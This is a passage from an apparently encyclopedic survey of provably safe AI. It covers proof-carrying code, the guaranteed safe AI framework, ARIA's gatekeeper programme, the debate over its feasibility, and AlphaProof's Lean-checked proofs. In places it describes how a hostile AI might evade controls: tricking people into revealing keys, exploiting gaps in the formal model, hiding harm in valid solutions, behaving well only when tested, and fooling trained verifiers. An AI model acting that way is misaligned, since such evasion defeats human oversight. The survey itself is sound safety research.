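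They compared the resulting system to drug regulation, in which a company must satisfy government experts before it sells a medicine. With AI, the hardware would enforce the rules, so every maker of powerful chips would have to take part. If this worked, it would probably count as pivotal in Yudkowsky's sense, because a careless developer would have no hardware that could run a dangerous program. It would also require the worldwide coordination that critics of proof oracles had considered unrealistic.

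### Letting an untrusted AI find the program and the proof

Tegmark and Omohundro divide producing proof-carrying code into four tasks: discovering an algorithm, specifying the program's requirements, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. People would control the specification, with help from AI. An untrusted AI could do everything else, because the proof checker would reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it.

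Finding a proof means searching through a vast number of strings of symbols. A proof of 40 binary digits has about 1.1 trillion candidates, but if the task can be split into two separate proofs of 20 digits each, there are only about 2.1 million in total. The saving depends on finding a good intermediate claim, which Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to do well. They pointed to rapid progress on theorems from Metamath, a library of formal mathematics whose proofs a 300-line program can check. An OpenAI system had proved 56.5 per cent of them in 2020, and a Meta system 82.6 per cent in 2022. These results were good evidence about mathematics but only indirect evidence about large programs, for which people had so far produced complete proofs only with enormous effort.

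The program itself was a harder problem, since the most capable AI systems are neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro thought that the insides of a language model were too messy to verify easily, and that the programs people finally deployed would generally not be neural networks. They argued that neural networks succeed because they are easy to train. Training adjusts millions of numbers a little at a time, and the text of an ordinary program can't be adjusted that way. Once a network has learned a method, however, an ordinary program might carry it out just as efficiently.

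Tegmark and Omohundro suggested two ways to get that program. The AI could write down what it has learned as code, as a physicist writes down an equation for a falling ball. They conceded that this might require an AI with human-level abilities, which some researchers think would come too late. Alternatively, a second AI could examine the network and extract its method, a task in mechanistic interpretability. One of their challenge problems would test this on a small scale. Researchers would train a network to sort lists, using examples produced by a known sorting algorithm, and see whether an automated tool could recover an algorithm from the network alone.

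Several of Tegmark and Omohundro's other challenge problems concern hardware. Researchers had already built a chip with a hidden capacitor that opens a back door after a rare instruction slowly charges it. A proof about the chip's intended design would not cover the capacitor, so Tegmark and Omohundro asked for designs that inspectors can check after manufacture. They also wanted devices that detect every physically possible form of tampering and erase their secret keys in response. They acknowledged that an attacker might then tamper with a device just to disable it. Another problem is to work out how far several sensors can confirm one another's readings, since a single camera can send a forged picture.

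Some of the applications they proposed don't require a definition of harm. A program could have an expiry date that the hardware enforces, or run only in certain places. A GPU could require a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working, so that whoever issues the tokens could shut down an AI by withholding them. Like Omohundro's early constraints, these limits apply to any AI, whatever its goals.

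### The argument for "the only path"

The subtitle of *Provably safe systems* calls the plan "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument for this runs roughly as follows:

1. Some powerful AI systems will be hostile, or hostile people will control them. Companies cannot prevent this by being careful, because models leak and developers release others openly.
2. If no proof exists that a system is safe, then there is some way to make it do harm.
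3. A sufficiently capable adversary may well find that way, and a hostile one will use it.
4. People therefore need systems for which a safety proof exists.
5. They also need to have the proof and check it, because a clever adversary can fake or manipulate any other kind of evidence.
6. A proof protects against an adversary of any intelligence. However clever an AI becomes, it cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.
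7. Other methods offer no such guarantee. Tests can reveal faults but cannot show that there are none, and training that makes bad behaviour rarer may leave inputs that still trigger it.

For the second premise, Tegmark and Omohundro rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is distinct from his incompleteness theorem. Under this theorem, a statement has a proof if it is true in every mathematical structure that fits the axioms. A safety claim without a proof is therefore false in at least one such structure, but that structure may not describe the actual machine. They add that computers have only finitely many states, which makes the premise much stronger. Given a complete description of a computer, someone could in principle list every state it can reach, and if none of those states is unsafe, the list is a proof of safety.

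A proof that a machine is safe may be hopelessly long. A single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. A machine may therefore be safe even though nobody can find or store a proof that it is, and an unsafe machine may have a flaw that no adversary could find. When people fail to prove that a system is safe, they learn only that they cannot be sure. That uncertainty is still a good reason to prefer a system with a proof, especially when an adversary may be much better than the system's makers at finding flaws.

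The sixth premise is true of anything the proof covers. If a proof establishes that a program opens a vault only when it receives a certain key, no input without that key will ever make the program open it, however long a superintelligence searches for one. But the superintelligence could trick somebody into revealing the key, or hire people to drill through the wall. More generally, it can look for differences between the formal model and the real vault. Omohundro had warned of this in 2013, and the 2023 plan addresses it by extending the proofs to hardware, so that less is left outside the model.

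The conclusion also depends on how much safety people demand. If they want a guarantee against every adversary, proof is the only listed method that could provide one. Someone willing to accept a small but uncertain risk could agree with all the criticisms of testing and still prefer a mixture of imperfect methods.

### World model, specification and verifier

It is rarely certain that a physical system is safe, so the next proposal set a limit on risk instead of requiring absolute safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) had 17 authors, including Tegmark, Omohundro and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. It defined a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which engineers produce from three components.

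The first component is a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. For each state of the world and each action, it gives a set of probability distributions over what may happen next, because people often cannot justify one exact probability. The second component is a safety specification, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) in a given world model. That number might be the probability that nobody is injured within a year. The third is a verifier, a program that calculates the number or proves a bound on it. The AI passes if the result is within a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues thought society should ideally decide collectively how much risk to permit.

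They set out a scale of assurance for each component:

| Component | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 1: a simulator that learned from data and that nobody can interpret; 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited; 4: models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
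| Safety specification | 0: none | 1: the intuitions of human judges; 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 5: rules that AI systems write and people audit; 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 2: standard tests; 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures; 6: testing that would cover every input if it ran forever; 9: a proved upper bound on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

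Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 8 means testing with a formula that calculates how much the tests have left uncovered when they stop. A high level on one scale can't make up for a low level on another, because a level 9 proof that uses a level 1 simulator rigorously proves something about a simulator that may be wrong. But the levels may differ within one system, so engineers could use a very exact model of a sensor and a much looser one of the people around it.

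Dalrymple and colleagues preferred this approach to testing because test results predict later behaviour only if conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably low on similar roads. But if other drivers learn that it always gives way and become more aggressive, that estimate may no longer apply. An AI might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

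Dalrymple and colleagues give examples ranging from converting programs between two languages to stabilising the climate, and the specifications are much harder to write for some than for others. For a program, "the new version does the same as the old one" is a good start. For many of the other examples, somebody has to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest scoring every outcome from 0 to 1 and choosing a default score that represents what people can normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to a score below the default and some alternative would have led to a better score.

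For example, suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug that leads to a score of 0.5, when another drug would have led to 0.7. If the default is 0.6, the doctor has harmed the patient. If the default is 0.4, the doctor has not, although the patient's condition is the same. A proof checker can apply this definition only after someone has chosen the default. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and admit that using it in a realistic world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

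They also considered the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. They replied that an AI can be dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, which would be impossible if nothing could predict the world well. This supports the claim that good predictions are possible, but it doesn't show that people could read and audit the model behind them, as they would need to do before trusting a proof based on it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested not trying to predict human behaviour in detail. Instead, the model would specify a range of things people might do, and the proof would have to hold for all of them.

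Someone would still have to find the proofs. Under the proposal, much of this work would go to an AI that learns only from mathematics and computer science and interacts only with a theorem prover. This AI closely resembles the proof oracle that critics had called useless, but its proofs would be about the safety of other AI systems.

### A worked example: keeping a tank from overflowing

Suppose an AI controls the drain of a ten-litre tank that starts empty. Water flows in at up to 2 litres a minute, and an open drain removes 4 litres a minute. At the start of each minute, the AI reads the water level and opens the drain for that minute if the tank holds 6 litres or more. The drain valve sometimes sticks shut. The specification requires the probability of an overflow during a 1,000-minute run to be at most 0.1 per cent.

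The world model treats the valve and the inflow differently. Each time the controller tries to open the valve, it sticks for that minute with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, whatever happened before. The model gives no probabilities for the inflow, so the proof has to cover every possible pattern up to 2 litres a minute, including one that an enemy has chosen. The proof has four steps:

1. If the tank holds less than 6 litres, the drain stays closed, and a minute later the tank holds less than 8.
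2. If the tank holds at least 6 litres but less than 8 and the drain opens, the level falls, because water leaves faster than it can enter.
3. If the valve sticks, the level rises by at most 2 litres and stays below 10. If the drain opens in the next minute, the level falls by at least 2 litres, to below 8.
4. The tank can therefore overflow only if the valve sticks in two successive minutes. For any such pair of minutes, the probability is at most 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. There are 999 pairs in 1,000 minutes, so the total probability is at most 999 in a million, just under 0.1 per cent.

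On the scales of Dalrymple and colleagues, the verifier is at level 10 because a person can read the whole proof. The specification is at level 3 because it covers only overflowing, and the world model is at level 3 if an engineer has audited it.

The proof only assumes that the sensor is accurate, that the inflow never exceeds 2 litres a minute, and that the valve sticks as rarely as it does in the model. Frost could keep a stuck valve stuck. A second failure would then almost always follow the first, and the bound for each pair of minutes would rise from one in a million to about one in 1,000. Over 999 pairs this adds up to nearly 100 per cent, so the proof would still be logically correct but would guarantee practically nothing.

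Dalrymple and colleagues include a simple way to allow for such mistakes. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, it stays right for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the tank, if ε is one in a million per minute, the probability that the model fails at some point in 1,000 minutes is about 0.1 per cent. Added to the risk within the model, this makes a total of about 0.2 per cent, twice the permitted limit. If ε is one in 10,000, the risk from the model's errors alone is about 9.5 per cent. Engineers have to estimate ε from measurements and experience, not proof, so the guarantee still depends partly on the kind of evidence that proof was supposed to replace.

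Monitoring can reduce this weakness. A meter on the inlet pipe could detect an inflow above 2 litres a minute and trigger a backup that shuts off the supply. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such a backup, with its own less demanding specification and a model that relies on weaker assumptions. They also suggest approving an AI for a limited time, after which it stops or switches to a safe mode unless it passes a new verification. These measures work well for assumptions that somebody has thought of and can measure, but the meter would not detect frost on the valve.

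### The gatekeeper in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple, one of these researchers, also designed Safeguarded AI, a programme to build such a system. His employer, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, launched the programme in April 2024. It committed £59 million over four years (ARIA, 2024). The agency wanted safety guarantees for AI like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. By the end of the programme, it intended to have a proof of concept in one field that others could scale up, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024).

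The original programme had three technical areas. The first, Scaffolding, was to produce a common language for world models and specifications, with software to maintain them and check proof certificates. According to Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the area's theoretical work in the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. The second area, machine learning, would use advanced AI to help experts model complicated systems and to train autonomous systems that a verifier could check. ARIA planned to fund this as a single large research effort.

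Teams in the third area would apply the results to real problems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* suggests energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The teams would first find out what customers needed and collect data. An estimated two to four groups would then receive much more money to use the tools in their own fields. ARIA moved this funding call forward after being advised to learn users' needs early. That was sensible, because a specification language is of little use if it can't express what a grid operator cares about. The agency later reorganised the programme around software tools and cybersecurity.

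The central part of the design was a "gatekeeper", which ARIA described as an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. An agent would propose an action or plan, and the gatekeeper would use the world model to work out the consequences. The proposal would go ahead only if there was a valid proof that its risk stayed within the limit for that application.

In the tank example, the agent might propose waiting until the tank holds 7 litres before opening the drain, to reduce wear on the valve. The tank could then hold almost 9 litres when the drain should open, and if the valve stuck even once, the tank could overflow. With the worst possible inflow, it would overflow in nearly 40 per cent of 1,000-minute runs. The agent cannot validly prove that the risk is below 0.1 per cent, so the gatekeeper blocks the change and the old controller keeps running.

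The old controller matters because an agent in charge of a physical process cannot always wait for permission. A grid operator has to balance supply and demand continuously, and a self-driving car cannot safely switch itself off on a motorway. The gatekeeper therefore needs a backup that can take over at any time, with its own proof that it will bring the system to a safe state.

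## The dispute over proofs about the physical world, 2024 to 2026

Critics of provable safety doubted that anyone could test a proof's assumptions about the dangers people fear most from AI, such as engineered viruses and mass deception. An engineer can do this for a water tank by measuring how it behaves. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), the most detailed critique, argued against both Tegmark and Omohundro's plan and the guaranteed safe AI framework of Dalrymple and colleagues.

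The fullest reply is Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann had co-written the framework and was helping to run ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. She argued that the approach deserved serious investment, even though it might fail and would not remove every risk from AI.

### What a proof contributes to a Mars landing

Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about the descent or about what would happen if a transistor burned out. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to about 40 per cent.

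Self-driving cars are closer to the systems that worry AI researchers, since they rely on machine learning and can kill people. Their developers also use formal verification, but they use it to check the car's simplified model of the road. No manufacturer sells a car with a proof that it will not crash. Dickson concluded that engineers can estimate how physical systems will behave but cannot guarantee it, and he accused the advocates of promising failure rates of zero.

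Ammann answered that this was a false choice. A proof can establish that two subsystems never run at the same time, or that a component has at most a 1 per cent chance of getting hotter than 15°C. This is a fair defence of the 2024 framework, which called for limits on probability, but a weaker one of Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote about what machines provably cannot do. The size of the limit also matters. If a DNA synthesiser had a 1 per cent chance of making a dangerous virus on each job, it would more likely than not have made at least one after 69 jobs.

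### Bounds instead of predictions

Any such limit still depends on the model. Ammann agreed that no model matches the world perfectly, but argued that it only has to be sound, meaning that everything it implies about the world is true. A model that implies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be right without anyone knowing whether the temperature is 12 or 43. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation. It includes everything that can happen, along with some things that can't, so a plan that is safe in the model is also safe in reality. However, some plans that are safe in reality will not be safe in the model, and so will be rejected.

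The same idea answers much of Dickson's objection about initial conditions. He argued that a prover would need extremely detailed measurements of the world at the start, and gave the example of a Google project that had mapped about one millionth of a human brain by 2024. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, which implies 1.4 million petabytes for a whole brain, and people had to correct it by hand. But only a model that makes exact predictions needs exact starting data. The proof about the water tank holds for any starting level below 8 litres, so a rough reading is enough. Ammann excluded systems with chaotic dynamics, in which small uncertainties can grow until the bounds include almost every outcome.

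Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, doubted that useful bounds were possible in the cases that matter. For example, it is easy to prove that a room will stay below 10,000 degrees, but that doesn't show the room is safe for people. In a comment on Ammann's post, he called the claim that people could find sound bounds with real content "risible". He had attended the workshop where the framework was drafted and had turned down an offer to be a co-author.

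Ammann's main example of a simple model that works is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation, and the hardest part to represent was the soft rubber hitting the ball. Adding three springs to the simulation made it accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. This shows that a model can leave out a lot and still be useful, but Ammann acknowledged that nobody had proved a limit on the model's error. The example therefore does not show that anyone can build the kind of model her argument needs.

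She relied on the monitor and backup controller, which the framework already recommended, to catch the remaining errors. Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring was an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This criticism seems too harsh, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks some of the conditions.

The backup also helps with Dickson's complaint that proofs about physical systems would cover only short periods. In a design called black-box simplex, the gatekeeper only has to show that the backup could still recover the system a couple of steps later. It repeats this check as the system runs and hands control to the backup before recovery becomes impossible. This could work well for a power grid with a reliable backup, but it would not help once someone has released a virus.

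### From particles to people

Dickson wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro disagreed in the comments on Dickson's post. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience. According to Omohundro, these theories hold for energies up to 10¹¹ electronvolts, while chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts.

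Another commenter replied that engineers don't work upwards from these laws. They use separate approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, adjust them to fit measurements, and overbuild to suppress effects the approximations leave out. The commenter argued that someone who knew only the fundamental theory and had never seen water freeze could not work out how it freezes under pressure. A third participant believed that a perfect computer could calculate the freezing point from the theory, but noted that simulating even an oxygen nucleus this way seemed far beyond existing supercomputers.

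Both sides could be right about the physics. But a proof that starts from the fundamental laws needs a limit on the error at every level, from particles up to the finished machine. Where nobody can calculate that limit, engineers have to measure it, and their measurements cover only the conditions they tested.

Proofs about human behaviour are harder still. Dickson asked how anyone could prove that a chatbot's answer will not spread misinformation, when a user might put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context. Ammann conceded that natural language was too open a domain for a formal definition of safety, and she also excluded problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Her approach could perhaps handle a city's demand for electricity, because averages are easier.

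The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich made a more general objection, which Ammann quotes: "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". A proof would require people to measure their own ignorance perfectly, including their ignorance of events nobody has imagined. Ammann replied that engineers don't have to define safety in general, because they can list the states that a particular system must never enter.

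This makes the specification manageable but leaves out harm elsewhere. A commenter on Dickson's post pointed out that a programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but could hardly prove that the program's ordinary messages will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. To state that theorem, the programmer would have to describe every way the rest of the world could break. Omohundro answered the usual complaint that no method can verify every program by saying that engineers can design their own programs to be easy to verify. That doesn't help with the other systems those programs will affect, because engineers can't redesign them all.

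An AI might also hide something harmful in a valid solution, a danger familiar from Christiano's genies. Ammann suggested requiring a proof that the solution is the only one, so that the AI can only supply it or withhold it. In the comments on her post, a critic asked what fraction of economically valuable work would meet this condition, and how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology. Another commenter proposed assuming that messages below a certain number of bits can't manipulate people, and rationing the AI's output accordingly, but admitted that nobody knows the right number.

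In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Robin Young argues that the limits are fundamental and not just practical. Young proves that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. This alone is not a serious obstacle to the gatekeeper, which only checks certificates and leaves the search to a powerful AI. Young's arguments from information theory and physical engineering are closer to Dickson's concerns, because they deal with the link between a specification and the world outside the computer.

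### Matching the proof to the machine

Tegmark and Omohundro had already asked for chips that inspectors can check for back doors after manufacture. Dickson thought that checking that a machine matches its proof might require taking the machine apart, and that giving inspectors such access would create security risks. People who use an AI over the internet can't see the machine. He concluded that proofs about deployed systems would require continuous physical inspection, and that AI companies were unlikely to agree to this.

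Ammann replied that cryptography can tie a proof to a specified system and show that nobody has altered it since, but she accepted that people would still have to trust the hardware. Her May 2026 plan for ARIA lists this as an open problem, since anyone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them. Dickson's objection therefore stands, but it also applies to testing, because a test report describes only the machine that the testers examined.

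### The case of the DNA synthesiser

Both sides used the example of a DNA synthesiser, which builds DNA from a sequence of letters that its user types in, but they often argued about different theorems.

Dickson considered a proof that a given sequence is harmless to people. He pointed out that in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and an infection may take years to do its damage. Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

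Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed a program to decide which sequences are safe. They assumed that a biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and that the machine would refuse to make anything else. A commenter on Dickson's post also complained that he had attacked a much more ambitious proposal than the real one. The approved list is a sensible and less ambitious idea, but Dickson had not invented the more ambitious one. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed proving that the risk from each sequence stays below a set limit, and Tegmark and Omohundro's own story about terrorists included a program that would release a design only with a proof that it was safe for humans.

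Its formal statement might be that, for every sequence *s*, the control program sends *s* to the chemical equipment only if *s* is on the list. A proof of this involves no biology, because the program only compares strings of letters. To conclude that the machine cannot make anything dangerous, people need several other claims as well:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The program sends only listed sequences to the equipment | A proof about the code |
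| The machine runs this program and no other | Proofs about the chip's design, and inspection of the actual chip |
| The equipment makes the sequence it receives | Measurements of how often it makes mistakes |
| Every sequence on the list is safe | The board's judgement, based on experiments |
| Nobody can join safe pieces into something dangerous | Biologists' judgement, and perhaps records of who orders what |
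| Nobody has a synthesiser without these controls | Laws and inspections |

The proof would ensure that an AI that hacked the user's computer could not make the machine produce an unlisted sequence. But the other claims matter just as much. For example, DNA has four letters, so there are about a million (4¹⁰) possible ten-letter pieces. If the board approved them all because none is dangerous alone, the list would contain the parts of every virus with a DNA genome.

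A list of forbidden sequences would inconvenience researchers less but would require harder judgements. A genome of 10,000 letters has 30,000 variants that differ from it by one letter and about 450 million that differ by two. A proof can show that the machine rejects all these variants, but only experiments or biological theory can show which of them are still dangerous, or whether a variant with 50 changes is still dangerous.

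Ammann defended something closer to the ambitious theorem. She argued that one could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a whole body, by pairing each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. Each simulation would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of only 100 nanometres. If the virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 3,000 on their surfaces, this would require 30,000 simulations. Because the bound is cautious, the test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

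This clever reduction shows that Dickson was wrong to treat a full simulation of the body as the only option. To show that it is sound, someone would have to establish that the list of surface proteins is complete, that the simulations never miss a dangerous interaction, and that viral proteins which are harmless separately cannot act together to let the virus in. The test also does not cover sequences that code for poisons. Ammann imagined combining the test with a library of antibodies and refusing to make any suspicious fragment without a known antibody. She admitted that all this was beyond existing capabilities.

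Omohundro was also worried about the problem in the last row of the table. A commenter suggested that a hostile AI could build its own equipment underground or off the planet, where proofs about approved machines would not apply. Omohundro called the problem "potentially huge". His long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the period before that infrastructure was in place would be the most dangerous.

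### Proof compared with testing

Ammann argued more broadly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. Her approach involves writing them down so that others can inspect and improve them, while testers often leave theirs unstated. Omohundro went further and repeated his 2023 argument that every defence against powerful AI needs proof.

This is a good case for using proof where good models exist. It is much less convincing elsewhere, because writing down a poor model does not make it accurate. Testing can also reveal behaviour that nobody included in a model, an advantage neither of them discussed. A crash test, for example, can do this because it uses a real car and a real wall.

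Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talked about closed, well-understood systems when arguing that guarantees were feasible, then switched to powerful AI in general when arguing that guarantees were important. Ammann answered that narrow uses could still matter a great deal. Verified software and secure power grids would make it harder for a hostile AI or person to do damage, whatever happened with chatbots. Christiano had answered the demand for a pivotal use in much the same way. Hatfield-Dodds agreed that better software security would be valuable but did not regard it as a substitute for making AI safe.

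They also disagreed about how much AI would help. Dickson accepted that it could speed up the search for proofs, but thought that building models and specifications was harder. Human experts had already spent millions of hours on the relevant science, so he doubted that AI with the abilities of a human expert would transform it soon. Ammann expected AI assistants to draft models and look for counterexamples while people checked the results. She noted that success rates on miniF2F, a collection of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year, but this was evidence of progress in proving, which Dickson had not disputed. For modelling, she had only early examples, such as WorldCoder, an AI system that writes a model of its surroundings as a computer program.

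Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration project prove him wrong. A defender replied that the framework was less than a year old and that ARIA was already funding projects to test it.

### How Safeguarded AI changed course

In April 2025 ARIA's programme seemed ready to provide such a demonstration. Nine teams across the UK had begun work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses of AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The most promising teams were supposed to move on to a larger second phase involving real physical systems.

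The programme dropped its machine-learning effort first. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected. He thought commercial models would soon acquire most of the skills he had meant to pay a specialist team to develop. Shortly before the application deadline, he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop, and they did. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for writing models and checking proofs.

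In January 2026 Dalrymple told the Guardian that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports the interview. He thought the next best thing was to control and limit the damage. He later became a technical adviser to the programme, and Ammann replaced him as director.

ARIA then cancelled the second phase for physical applications, although it let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few. The agency had wanted to show that developers could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of an open-ended chat service. It had assumed that the most dangerous models might not become openly available, but now judged that the rapid spread of capable models had disproved this. In the May 2026 plan, ARIA added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less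 likely. The programme would focus on helping society withstand attacks, starting with cybersecurity.

The new work is about software and computer hardware. Dalrymple's favourite candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware secure, including code that runs on millions of Android devices. According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a post from within the agency, teams work in eight-week sprints so they can adjust their ambitions as AI improves. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a further call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds a product, which a separate team uses AI tools to attack.

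The physical side has produced much less. One team studied medicine supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, and built mathematical models of how the chains work. It is now working with companies to develop and test AI tools. Other researchers have been working on the common language for models and specifications, which ARIA's *Funded projects* describes as a planned dissertation-length definition. Some of these theory projects have closed and others are still running.

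ARIA's 2026 accounts of the programme mention no power grid, clinical trial or other physical system that operates under the kind of guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues described. The May 2026 plan lists "concrete, deployed, quantitatively guaranteed systems" among the programme's hoped-for results. The nearest precedent it cites is an American military research programme that put formally verified software in a helicopter. The software withstood sustained attempts to hack it, but, as with the Mars lander, the proof did not cover the flight itself.

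Dickson had expected formal verification to succeed with code and struggle with the physical world. ARIA's new priorities fit that forecast but don't confirm it, because the agency gave other reasons for the change and cancelled the larger physical projects before they could succeed or fail. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and ARIA has not decided whether to fund another round of applications before then.

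## AI systems trained to produce Lean-checked mathematics, 2024 to mid-2026

While Ammann and Dickson argued about viruses and power grids, AI companies were starting to require formal proofs in mathematics, where a specification can be one line long and nobody has to model the physical world. They did so less from fear of their own systems than because language models often write convincing arguments that contain a false step, which a proof checker rejects. Checking also takes no human time, so developers can use the results in training.

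Both reasons appear in the papers on two prominent systems. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as a remedy for AI reasoning that nobody can reliably verify. Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) describes Lean as a fast and reliable source of reward for the company's system of the same name. Both systems have the main parts of a proof oracle: a large model that nobody has to trust proposes proofs, and a small program accepts or rejects them. Christiano's filter would also have hidden the proofs from readers, which neither system does.

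### From a question in words to a checked proof

Suppose somebody wants a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The problem first needs formalisation. One way to put it in Lean is to claim that for every natural number *n* there is a prime greater than *n*:

```
theorem bigger_prime (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by
  sorry
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∧ means "and". The AI has to replace `sorry` with a proof, which it does in roughly this way:

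1. A neural network reads the claim and suggests several tactics, commands that each carry out a step of a proof. One that Hubert and colleagues use as an illustration sets *p* to the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1, where *n*! is the product of the numbers from 1 to *n*. If *n* is 4, then *n*! + 1 is 25 and *p* is 5.
2. Lean carries out the tactic and returns whatever remains to be proved. Here there are two goals, that *p* is prime and that *p* is greater than *n*. The second is true because every number from 2 to *n* divides *n*!, and so leaves a remainder of 1 when it divides *n*! + 1.
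3. The search continues from each remaining goal and drops choices that lead nowhere. Setting *p* to *n*! + 1 itself would be such a choice, since 25 is not prime.
4. When no goals remain, Lean's kernel checks the whole proof. AlphaProof's developers also run a command to confirm that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. They need it because the search uses temporary axioms for bookkeeping, and these would make every claim provable if they stayed in the finished proof.
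5. If the proof passes, the system returns it, and in training its steps also become examples for the network to learn from. If the search runs out of time, there is no answer.

Anyone who relies on the result has to compare only the theorem's first line with the original question.

### Lean's verdict as a reward

AlphaProof's network had 3 billion parameters and first learned from code, mathematical text and about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib. The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts. This requires many problems and a quick way to tell success from failure, but people had written far too few problems in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, and it turned about 1 million of them into about 80 million formal statements.

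Many of these translations were wrong. Shortly before the 2024 competition, the translator correctly translated 30 of 50 representative Olympiad problems, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. The errors did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could still learn from a mistranslated problem. For example, *a* + 1/*a* is at least 2 for every positive number *a*, but if the translator leaves out "positive", the claim becomes false, since *a* = −1 gives −2. AlphaProof spends about half its attempts trying to refute statements instead of proving them, and it learns as much from a valid refutation as from a proof.

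The system loses one point for every tactic it uses, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic leaves one goal that needs two more steps and another that needs five, the score from there is −5, not −7, because only the longer branch counts. This encourages the system to split problems into parts of similar difficulty. Attempts that end without a proof or a refutation do not change the network.

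People could not have checked the proof attempts in place of Lean. Spending one hour grading a single attempt at each of the 80 million statements would take one person about 40,000 years of full-time work. The project also needed a lot of computing power. The translations took about 100,000 TPU days (a TPU is Google's own AI processor), and the main training took another 80,000, equivalent to running 4,000 TPUs for 20 days.

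Lean is also harder to exploit than the trained verifiers that Kirchner and colleagues used, which sneaky provers learned to fool. A network could earn a reward for proving a false statement only by finding a bug in Lean or the software around it.

### AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the most prestigious mathematics competition for school students. Contestants attempt six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the problems, and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem in the competition, which only five contestants solved.

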